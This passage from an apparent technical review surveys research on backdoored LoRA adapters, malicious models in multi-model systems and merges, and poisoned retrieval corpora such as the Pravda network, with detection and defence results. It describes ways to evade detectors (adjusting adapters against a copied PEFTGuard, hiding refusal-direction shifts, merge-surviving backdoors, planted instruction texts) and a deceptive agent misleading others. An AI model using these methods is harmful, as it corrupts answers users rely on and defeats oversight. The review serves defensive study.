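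All three detectors read only attention matrices, which may also be the wrong part of the adapter to examine. While running a poisoned adapter with a 73% attack success rate, Lelle replaced the outputs of some of its matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of one kind of feed-forward matrix, which processes each token separately, cut attack success to 3%, while replacing those of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. The experiment covered only one adapter. Adapters that change only attention matrices must keep any backdoor there, but many adapters change both attention and feed-forward matrices.

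### An attacker who knows about the detector

Sun and colleagues published their collection, so an attacker could use it to build a copy of PEFTGuard and adjust a poisoned adapter until the copy no longer flags it. When they tried this with one method at a moderate setting, 65% of the adjusted adapters got past PEFTGuard itself. The average attack success rate fell from almost 100% to 79%, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 97%. At a stronger setting, every adapter got through, but attack success fell to 46%.

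Sun and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for the attacker. It seems acceptable for someone who publishes adapters, because a backdoor that works four times in five is still useful. Attack success also varied widely between the adjusted adapters, and a publisher can make several and upload the most effective one. Adding random noise, by contrast, never got an adapter past the detector.

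Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detectors against an attacker trying to evade detection, and both list this as an open problem.

### Lelle's two detectors

Lelle built one detector of each kind and tried both on several base models, which makes it possible to compare how well they travel.

The weight detector measured the norm of each of an adapter's 196 updates, adjusted for matrix size, and calculated how much those norms varied within the adapter. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the norms varied more in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, for an AUROC of 1.00. But the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, so a fifth clean adapter could have scored above some of the poisoned ones.

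On the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell to 0.65, and the random starting weights affected the statistic more than the poison did. On Llama 3.2 1B it fell to 0.56, although four of the other statistics Lelle had calculated separated the groups perfectly. That is weak evidence for those four, because with 19 statistics and only six adapters, some could easily succeed by chance. The cut-off set at rank 16 also missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a user could choose the right cut-off if somebody had worked one out for each rank and base model.

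The behavioural detector put each of 21 phrases in front of the test injections and recorded how many injections the filter let through. A clean filter should catch nearly all of them whatever the phrase. Lelle used two warning signs: a phrase that got far more injections through than average, and a high average across all phrases. The test takes over a thousand short runs of the model, whereas the weight statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

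When the 21 phrases included the trigger, the detector caught all 30 poisoned adapters and raised no false alarms. It did equally well when Lelle removed the trigger but kept five phrases that shared its distinctive token. When Lelle removed those five too, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the warning sign used. The adapters it missed all had fewer than 20 poisoned examples, and their backdoors were unreliable.

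In a small test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the same cut-off flagged all six poisoned adapters and passed the clean one. The choice of phrases was a more serious weakness. When Lelle trained adapters with a longer trigger made of common words, none of the other kinds of phrase set off the backdoor, and the first warning sign failed completely.

Lelle suggests using both detectors and treating an adapter as suspect if either flags it. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weight statistic caught all six poisoned adapters that the behavioural detector had missed under one or other of its warning signs. However, the combination depends on the weight statistic, which would need to be recalibrated for each base model.

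Probing is also harder for most adapters than it was for Lelle's filter. The filter gives one of two answers, and Lelle knew which one the attacker wanted. To probe DoseHelper, the clinic would have to guess what might trigger a backdoor, then check every dose in the answers with a pharmacist or against a trusted reference.

### Using a suspect adapter anyway

Some defences leave the adapter in place and try to stop the backdoor from working. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, screen each question as it arrives. LoRA first multiplies the incoming vector by A, which produces a short vector of r numbers, and then by B. Obidov and colleagues found that a trigger tends to make this short vector unusually large at a few tokens. For each place where the adapter attaches to the model, they calculate

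s = M × log(1 + M/m)

where M is the vector's largest size at any token in the question and m is its average size. If M is 10 and m is 5, s is about 11. If M is 10 and m is 1, so that one token stands out sharply, s is about 24.

The system first runs 40 ordinary questions and selects the 5% of places where s varies least. It then rejects any question whose average score across those places is far above normal. Detection depends heavily on which places are monitored. Monitoring every place caught 81% of triggered questions, and monitoring a random 5% caught 55%.

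Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 poisoned adapters for five base models. It rejected 98.5% of triggered questions and let through 96.6% of clean ones. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and checking each question took about 30 milliseconds. LoRAScan avoids the main difficulty of the weight classifiers because it needs no examples of poisoned adapters. But it needs the separate A matrix, so it can't protect someone who downloads only a merged model. Obidov and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to avoid these spikes, but don't report testing such an adapter.

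LoRAScan rejects 3.4% of clean questions, so a clinic that asks DoseHelper 200 questions a day would have about seven of them rejected. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 questions, LoRAScan would reject about 3,400 clean questions for each triggered one it stops, and the staff would probably switch it off. This ratio is better for a system open to the public, where an attacker may send the trigger repeatedly.

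*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing a model's behaviour while it runs, aimed at backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. The method runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and subtracts the average internal state for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. The result is a "refusal direction", which roughly represents the model's tendency to refuse. In the poisoned adapters that Huo and colleagues examined, this direction had moved further from the base model's than it had in a clean adapter. The patch pushes the model's internal state back towards the original direction in the last eight layers, without changing the adapter file.

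| Base model | Adapter's task | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 77% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 74% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 78% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | Commonsense | 74% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense | 75% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | Commonsense | 79% | 71% |

These are averages over five attacks. Building the patch took less than 20 seconds, and average accuracy on the adapter's own task fell by at most about two points, although it fell by eight in one case. Even in the best row, the backdoor worked more than a third of the time. When Huo and colleagues trained poisoned adapters to keep their refusal direction close to the base model's, the patch became much less effective. On Llama 3 8B, it had cut one attack's success rate to 21%, but it cut the adapted version's only to 61%.

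LoRA-Patch would also do little against a backdoor like the one in the DoseHelper example. The model should answer a question about the dose of a blood thinner, so making it more inclined to refuse harmful requests wouldn't correct the number it gives.

A more familiar remedy is to train the adapter further on clean examples, but the results are inconsistent. In the LoRAScan tests, this reduced the average success rate of the backdoors from 97% to 9%, but it also damaged some models. Llama 3's rate of compliance with harmful requests that contained no trigger rose from 3% to 52%. In Huo and colleagues' tests, further training made almost no difference to attack success. Sun and colleagues got better results with a method that also blends in the base model's original weights, which reduced attack success from 100% to 7% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. They tested it on one adapter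 that classified film reviews, with 5,000 clean examples to train on. Someone who downloads an adapter because they lack training data may not have that many.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* covers a wider range of methods and similarly reports that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

### False alarms on a large hub

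A detector that does well on a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned adapters can be far less useful on a hub where almost every adapter is clean. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters and 10 of them are poisoned. (Nobody knows the true number.) A detector with 90% recall, meaning that it catches 90% of the poisoned ones, and a false-alarm rate of 1% gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
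|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 1,009 | about 98,991 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged adapters is actually poisoned. Catching all ten poisoned adapters instead of nine would hardly change this, since it would add only one correct flag. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

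None of the published tests could establish a rate that low. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean adapters for each base model, but a detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of 50. On this hub, 6% would mean about 6,000 false alarms. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 11,000, a test would need about 33,000 clean adapters and no false alarms.

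The right response to a flag depends on who receives it. A hub that deleted all 1,009 flagged adapters would be unfair to about 1,000 honest publishers. A clinic choosing among three equally good adapters loses little by avoiding the flagged one, even though it is probably not poisoned.

A hub could instead use the flags to decide which adapters to examine more closely. If it gave the 1,009 flagged adapters a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests made mistakes independently, about eight poisoned and 10 clean adapters would remain, few enough for people to investigate. Independence is a big assumption, because two tests that react to the same harmless oddity, such as an unusual training method, would share many false alarms. Behavioural probing would be a natural second test because it uses different evidence, but someone would have to write suitable probes for a thousand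 adapters with different tasks.

Nobody seems to have published results from running any of these detectors on adapters from a real hub. The published tests used adapters that researchers had trained for the purpose, with known labels and consistent settings. Real adapters come in many ranks and types, and *Audit Before You Merge* found that a search often lists them under the wrong base model. A detector calibrated for one base model and one rank would therefore often score kinds of adapters it had never been tested on.

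If poisoned adapters are rare, a detector's false-alarm rate can be estimated by running it on real adapters without labels. Nearly all the flags will be false alarms, so the share of adapters flagged would be a good estimate of the rate. The 958 Llama adapters collected for *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs* would be enough for a first estimate.

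## Experiments with malicious specialist models in shared systems

A poisoned adapter affects the people who load it. Specialist models often share a system with models from other contributors, so the damage a malicious one can do also depends on how the system combines them. The system may send most questions to the malicious model, or the other models may outvote it.

### One malicious model among six

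In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of combining models. They started with five benign specialist models, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and added one malicious model. They made malicious models by giving a model hostile instructions, shifting its internal state while it ran (activation steering), fine-tuning it on bad answers, or training it with reversed rewards. They used ten public datasets to measure safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and instruction following.

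Two of the eight methods are routers, which send each question to one model. In two others, debate and feedback, the models exchange text, and in feedback they revise their answers after other models comment on them. Two methods use the scores that models give to each possible next token. One averages the scores, and the other, the contrastive method, pushes the best model's scores away from the worst model's. The last two, greedy soup and DARE TIES, merge the models' weights, and DARE TIES first discards many of each model's weight changes.

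The table shows how far the average over the ten datasets fell with the most damaging malicious model. The drops are relative, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% drop.

| Method | Worst drop reported | Worst drop recalculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Graph router | 35% | 33% |
| Language-model router | 22% | 19% |
| DARE TIES | 8% | 5% |
| Feedback | 7% | 7% |
| Debate | 5% | 6% |
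| Contrastive scores | not given | 7% |
| Averaged scores | none | none |
| Greedy soup | none | none |

The two columns differ slightly, probably because the researchers averaged differently, but the routers lose far more than anything else in both. Yang and colleagues conclude that systems are more robust when they combine models at a deeper level, through scores or weights. The contrastive method is an exception, as its score on school mathematics problems fell from 57% to 22%. It depends heavily on which models it treats as best and worst, so one bad model can have a large effect.

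The smaller drops are hard to interpret. Nearly all of the loss for DARE TIES came from one dataset of graph problems, and its average on the other nine rose slightly. Adding a malicious model sometimes improved results, as when debate's score on one instruction-following test rose from 44% to 61%. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that routing is fragile, but much weaker evidence about how the other methods rank.

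The attacks harmed safety the most. Scores on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, fell by 22% on average across all the methods. In the worst case, the graph router's score fell from 61% to 17%. Hostile instructions did the least damage of the four attacks, lowering the performance of the routers and the text-based methods by only 3% to 4% on average, so studies that test only hostile instructions may underestimate the danger. The damage grew with the number of malicious models, and with five in the pool, the CocoNot score fell by 88%.

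### How well outside judges repaired the damage

Yang and colleagues then tried to detect and remove the malicious model. An outside judge scored each model's first answers, and the system disabled the models with the lowest scores. The team tested two judges, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a reward model, which predicts how good people will find an answer. They also tested defences without a judge, such as having the models vote on which of them looked suspicious.

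These defences recovered 95.3% of the original performance according to the paper's abstract, and 96.8% according to its introduction. The introduction's figure covers only the two outside judges, while the abstract's also includes the defences without a judge, which did 4.5 points worse, at about 92.3%. The average of 96.8, 96.8 and 92.3 is 95.3, so the figures are consistent.

The "recovered" percentage is the defended system's score divided by its original score, so it overstates how much of the damage the defence repaired. On the same datasets, the attacked systems kept about 84% of their original scores with no defence (counting any score above the original as 100%). The judges reduced the average loss from about 16% to 3%. That is still a good result, and it needs little compute, since a 7-billion-parameter model was a good enough judge. CocoNot remained the weak point, with an average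 recovery of 89% and a worst case of 75%. The researchers tried these defences only on the routers and the text-based methods.

A more serious limitation is that the malicious models were obviously bad. On its own, the steered model scored below 3% on eight of the ten datasets, and the model trained with reversed rewards solved no problems on one programming test. Anyone who tested these models before admitting them would have rejected them. A backdoored specialist answers well until the trigger appears, so it would probably pass such tests and get high marks from the judge.

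### Why routing is fragile

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng and colleagues put two malicious models from the *Among Us* research into a pool of eight. They used a simple router that relies on contributors' descriptions. For comparison, they ran the same questions through a debate and through LLM Blender, which ranks all the models' answers and combines the top three.

| Method | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | CocoNot (declining requests) | ARC (science questions) |
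|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, six honest models | 65% | 47% | 86% |
| Routing, with two malicious models added | 19% | 13% | 46% |
| Debate, six honest models | 66% | 28% | 83% |
| Debate, with two malicious models added | 63% | 29% | 82% |
| LLM Blender, six honest models | 65% | 30% | 89% |
| LLM Blender, with two malicious models added | 65% | 31% | 89% |

The router chose a malicious model for 82% to 93% of the questions. Choosing at random would have given the two models 25%.

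Simple arithmetic shows why this is so damaging. If honest models score h, a malicious one scores m, and the router sends it a share p of the questions, the system scores

(1 − p)h + pm

If the honest models score 80% and the malicious one scores 20% but receives 85% of the questions, the system scores 0.15 × 80 + 0.85 × 20 = 29%. If the malicious model received only a quarter of the questions, the system would score 65%. The number of honest models doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more helps only if the router sends them a larger share of the questions.

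Now suppose five of the same honest models and the malicious one vote on yes-or-no questions, with a coin toss to settle ties. If the models make their mistakes independently, the five honest models alone get 94% right. Adding the malicious model reduces this to 87%, which is still better than any single honest model. Real models share many mistakes, especially when they come from the same base model, so 94% is optimistic. But under voting, the malicious model gets only one vote in six regardless of its description, while under routing, an attractive description can get it chosen for nearly every question.

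The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many questions the steered model received in the *Among Us* tests. That model alone scored 0.3% on CocoNot, and adding it cut the graph router's score from 61% to 17%. If nothing else changed, the router must have sent it about 73% of the questions. Yang and colleagues had trained both of their routers on sample questions, so training a router doesn't necessarily stop it from sending questions to a malicious model.

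In one example, two people bake 30 and 60 cookies, eat ten, and put the rest in a box. With only honest models in the pool, the language-model router picked a specialist in Python programming, which correctly answered that the box held 80. When a malicious model was available, the router picked it instead, and it subtracted the ten cookies twice and answered 70. Its working looked plausible, and the user would have had no second answer to compare it with.

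Combining answers doesn't protect against every kind of bad contributor. Feng and colleagues also added a model with consistent opinions to a pool of eight and measured how far it pulled the system's answers from the balanced pool's position (0) towards its own (1). A single copy moved both the router and LLM Blender to 1. The malicious models had barely affected LLM Blender, perhaps because its ranking step can reject a poor answer but may still rank a well-written opinion highly. Debate gave erratic results as the researchers added copies. Model swarms, a method that searches for the best-scoring mixture of the models' weights, ranged between 0.4 and 0.8.

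### Why anyone would accept the risk

Feng and colleagues ran these tests in a paper arguing for community contribution. They report that the best combinations of up to 32 contributed models beat the strongest conventional models by 15.4%, averaged over five subject areas. The combinations also beat Llama 3.1 405B by 17%, although that model has 2.4 times as many parameters as all 32 contributed models together. In a blind comparison, 30 people preferred the combined system's answer 71% of the time and a single contributor's answer 11% of the time.

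The best method in each area beat the strongest conventional model by about 3% to 6% on general questions, reasoning and knowledge, by 22% on safety, and by 46% on following instructions, where a reward model gave the scores. This shows that small models from many sources can together outperform a large model of the same generation. It doesn't show that a community system could beat the best models of late 2026, because the conventional models were mostly open ones from around 2024, chosen to match the age of the contributed models.

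Diversity accounted for part of the gain. Among pools of eight models, the most varied did 13.8% better on average than the least varied. A system that accepted models only from a few trusted institutions would be easier to protect but would lose some of this benefit.

The test with two malicious models included none of the three best-performing methods, which train the contributed models together. Feng and colleagues recommend deeper integration for both performance and safety, but their evidence is much stronger for performance.

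### When the honest models don't know the answer

Debate held up well in both studies, but *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) reports much worse results for a similar system. In this system, called Mixture of Agents, three models answer a question, three more use those answers to write improved ones, and a seventh writes the final answer. One deceptive model among the seven cut the system's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general question answering, from 49.2% to 37.9%, which erased the entire gain from combining models.

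The effect was larger on a reading test. The researchers divided a long passage among the models and gave none of it to the model that wrote the final answer. Accuracy was 92.8% when every model was honest and 44.3% when one was deceptive. The final model scored 37.9% when it worked alone without the passage. In related tests where the other models had the whole passage, larger final models resisted deception better, although going from 70 to 405 billion parameters made little difference.

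The test was artificial, since Wolf and colleagues gave the honest helpers the correct answer and told the deceptive helper to argue for a wrong answer. But its division of information resembles real use, where people add specialists to supply knowledge that other models lack, as when a knowledge card supplied election results that Codex didn't have. If a clinic's system contains one specialist on drug doses and five models that know little about them, the five can't reliably outvote a wrong dose. The voting example above assumed that every honest model was right 80% of the time. If they were only guessing, and right 50% of the time, adding more of them would give no protection. A clinic would need at least two independent specialists on any subject where a mistake is dangerous.

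### Malicious models that test well

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023), an early public demonstration, showed that a harmful model can differ only slightly from a harmless one. Huynh and Hardouin edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin when asked who first set foot on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's.

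The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because ToxiGen covers toxic language, not moon landings. One question about Apollo 11 would have exposed the edit, but a tester has to guess which of a model's vast number of facts to check.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two announced what they had done. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload, and Huynh described the model as mostly educational. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in raising alarm. The demonstration is still sound, but it covers only one fact in one model that was not very powerful even then.

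If a user merges a tampered model with others, the harmful change may fade, because merging scales down what each model contributes. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed merging a suspect model with several others as a defence, which should weaken its backdoor even if some of the others have different backdoors. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing backdoors in image classifiers succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging, while backdoors designed to survive merging succeeded more than 90% of the time.

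*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, found the same pattern in language models. It tested four methods of merging one backdoored specialist with two clean ones, all based on Llama 3 8B. An ordinary backdoor worked on every triggered input before merging and on none afterwards. A backdoor designed for merging still worked on 92% to 100% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on clean inputs was at most 3.4 points lower than in a merge of clean models.

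Adding more clean models didn't reduce attack success, which stayed at 100% in merges for up to six tasks. Giving the backdoored model a very small share of the merge did weaken the backdoor, but it also removed most of the specialist skill the model was included to provide. At a share of one fifth, the backdoor still worked well.

Yuan and colleagues also tried three defences on the merged model.

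| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording each input with another model | 38% to 45% | Up to 2 points lower |
| Checking each word against a clean reference model | 0% for a fixed output, about 70% for wrong labels | 5 to 28 points lower |
| Further training on clean examples, then removing some weights | 100% | Up to 3 points lower |

Checking against a reference model stopped the backdoor that made the model produce a fixed, irrelevant word. The check mostly failed when the backdoor made the model choose a wrong but plausible label, which is closer to what a real attacker would want. It also reduced accuracy on clean inputs enough that it would be hard to use. Rewording is more practical, though the backdoor still worked about four times in ten.

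As with adapters, whoever combines specialists has to test the combination as well as the parts. Wang, Wang and colleagues showed in *From Purity to Peril* that several models that look harmless can merge into a backdoored one. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant in one specialist until somebody merges it with another model.

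These attacks could also get past greedy soup, which lost nothing in the *Among Us* tests because it leaves out any model that lowers its score. A backdoored specialist that is good at its job could raise the score, and greedy soup would then include it.

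## Experiments and audits on poisoned retrieval corpora

Poisoning a retrieval corpus takes only a planted document, with no training and no access to the language model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that such a document must meet. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering from retrieved documents. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.)

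To meet the retrieval condition, a poisoned document must rank among the top matches for the target question. If a system retrieves five passages, a document ranked sixth has no effect, however persuasive it is. To meet the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when the document is in the prompt.

Suppose someone plants a page that overstates the maximum dose of a blood thinner. A question about children's painkillers will never retrieve that page, but one about the blood thinner may retrieve it along with the genuine guideline, leaving the model to choose between two maximum doses.

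Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker picks the questions and the false answers in advance but can't read the corpus or query the language model. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker also had no access to the retriever, the software that searches the corpus. The researchers planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave the false answer 97% of the time. None of five earlier attack methods reached 70%.

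The size of the corpus hardly matters here, even though the five planted texts are only about one in half a million of its 2.7 million texts. The search discards nearly everything before the model reads anything, so the planted texts compete only with other texts about the same question, and this corpus usually had very few of those.

### Whether the early rates hold

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on the same question set, Natural Questions, with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which answered from the top five passages. The attack's success rate was 62%. They attributed the drop from the original result mainly to the change of model, which they made because Google had withdrawn the original one.

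Attack success dropped much more when Zhang and colleagues added texts that answer the target questions correctly, making a medium and a large expansion of each corpus. For most of the Natural Questions, only one of the five passages retrieved from the original corpus had contained the right answer. The table gives attack success for PoisonedRAG and the more resilient version of CorruptRAG. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced this newer attack for attackers who can plant only one text per question.

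| Question set | PoisonedRAG, original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion | CorruptRAG, original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

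Most of PoisonedRAG's decline seems to come from the retrieval condition. Zhang and colleagues scored retrieval of the planted texts from 0 to 1, where 1 means the search returned all the planted texts and nothing else. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's score fell from 0.96 in the original corpus to 0.48 in the medium expansion and 0.19 in the large one, as true texts replaced planted ones in the search results.

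An attack's success also depends on the generation condition. In the medium expansion, CorruptRAG had a retrieval score of 0.40, slightly below PoisonedRAG's, yet it succeeded 50% of the time against PoisonedRAG's 11%. Fewer of its texts reached the prompt, but those that did were more likely to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

A simpler attack may be enough. Planted texts that instructed the model to give a certain answer worked 94% of the time on the original Natural Questions corpus, far more often than PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues say such instructions are easier to detect. They also worked much less often when true texts were plentiful. The success rate of a version tuned to the retriever fell from 97% to 14% in the medium expansion.

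All ten language models in the benchmark were vulnerable on the original corpus. Anthropic's Claude was markedly more resistant than the rest, so developers can evidently train or design a model to rely less readily on what it retrieves. All ten models date from before June 2025, so the ranking may well have changed.

More complex systems varied in how well they resisted attack. In multi-turn conversations, the system rewrites the user's question before searching, and texts written to match the original question became less effective. FLARE, which retrieves documents only when it determines that it needs them, was also hard to attack. The benchmark's agents were vulnerable, and attacks designed for question answering worked on them with little change. These agents looked up solutions to similar past tasks and used them as a guide, so a planted entry could steer their next actions.

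The early success rates therefore hold for questions that few documents answer, but are far too high for questions that many documents answer correctly. However, people often add a corpus to a model because information on the subject is scarce.

### Filters and cross-checks

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. Filters try to remove planted texts before they reach the model. One filter uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, to catch unnatural wording, and another looks for texts whose vectors have an unusual length. AstuteRAG checks the retrieved passages against one another and against what the model learned in training. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. TrustRAG combines a filter with changes to how the model uses the remaining passages.

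These are the results on the original Natural Questions corpus.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG: attack success | PoisonedRAG: correct answers | CorruptRAG: attack success | CorruptRAG: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
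| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

The simple filters did not help, probably because a planted text can be ordinary, fluent prose with one false statement in it. A cross-check can draw on more information, but AstuteRAG had little to check against when most of the passages were planted and agreed with each other.

TrustRAG did by far the best against the attacks, but it also reduced accuracy. The benchmark's Phantom attack got almost none of its planted texts into the prompt, so its results show roughly how much each defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. The system answered 99% of those questions correctly with no defence, 95% with AstuteRAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. A clinic might accept TrustRAG's loss of accuracy for questions about doses but not for questions about opening hours. An attacker who knew how TrustRAG's filter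 worked might do better than these attacks did.

### Voting, passage by passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each retrieved passage separately. A bad passage can then spoil only one answer, whereas in an ordinary system it can mislead the model about everything else in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote among the separate answers. For longer answers, it either keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from them, or combines the model's predictions one token at a time.

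A clinic's system might retrieve five passages about a blood thinner and give the dose that most of them state. If two are planted and the three genuine ones agree on the right dose, the system gives the right dose, but three planted passages that state the same wrong dose would outvote the two genuine ones.

Two planted passages can also be enough, because a genuine passage doesn't always answer the question. If one of the three genuine passages covers side effects but gives no dose, the vote is tied two to two, and if two of them give no dose, the wrong dose wins two to one.

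Xiang and colleagues turned this arithmetic into a guarantee. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker can plant k′ of them. The planted passages push the lowest-ranked genuine ones off the list, so k − k′ genuine passages remain. The attacker can't change the outcome if, among the votes of those remaining passages,

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > k′

If two of five passages are planted, three are genuine. If all three genuine passages give the right dose, the margin is 3, which exceeds the number of planted passages, so the answer is safe whatever the planted passages contain. If one of the three gives a wrong dose by mistake, the margin is only 1, and two planted votes for that same wrong dose would win.

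In the main tests of RobustRAG, the system retrieved ten passages from Google Search and the attacker controlled one. A correct answer was guaranteed for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. These are worst-case figures, and real attacks did much less damage. Two kinds of attack succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG, but up to 100% of the time against an undefended system. With RobustRAG, answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual.

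The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of planted passages and weakens as that number rises. With five of the ten passages planted, it covered no questions. It also requires the useful genuine passages to outnumber the planted ones, and it does not prevent planted passages from ranking highly in the search.

A user also cannot get a certificate for a new answer, because computing one requires a set of clean passages and the correct answer. The percentages therefore describe a system's performance on test questions. The clinic could use them to compare systems, but not to check an answer about a particular patient.

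Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a trusted search engine. This is reasonable for popular questions, but PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, and in the benchmark those texts took nearly all of the top five places. That is far outside the conditions RobustRAG's guarantee covers, so the 31% attack success in the table doesn't contradict the guarantee.

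### The Pravda network

A chatbot that searches the web uses the open web as its corpus, and pro-Russian publishers appear to have tried to poison it on a large scale. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed at 49 countries. Few people seem to read the sites; The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. Some researchers concluded that the articles were meant for language models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

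For that report, published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread and found that the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. The figure spread widely, but Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions or its scoring rules, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had included in the 33% some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

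In an April 2025 test, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, four times in each place, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network. Four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. About a third of the other answers that cited the network presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives it more credit than it deserves.

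Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. Of the 34 citations, 14 came in reply to questions taken from NewsGuard and 20 in reply to the team's own narrow questions, which closely matched Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

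That inference is too strong. A data void explains why a chatbot cites a site, but the owner may have built the site to fill that void, and publishing millions of articles is a good way to become the only source on thousands of obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Their evidence is better read as showing a limit on what the network can achieve, which closely fits the laboratory results. A planted text succeeds where few true texts compete with it and mostly fails elsewhere.

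### Later audits

Questions aimed at data voids produce much higher rates, as expected if the voids are the weak point. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and about 70% of them repeated the claim. Of the answers that repeated it, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% and presented it as true in 28%, or roughly 20% of its 128 answers. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%, or roughly 34% of its 128 answers.

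One question was whether Russia had captured a certain Ukrainian village, which according to GDI it had not. Mistral answered it eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact, so a test that asks a question only once can miss the problem.

The rates are lower with broader questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test run with NewsGuard on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The testers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either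 but still debunked most of the stories.

A study by the British think tank Demos used claims from one Russian influence operation, the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice, and collected 3,000 answers from five models, according to *AI Manipulation* by Miller, who co-wrote the study. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them.

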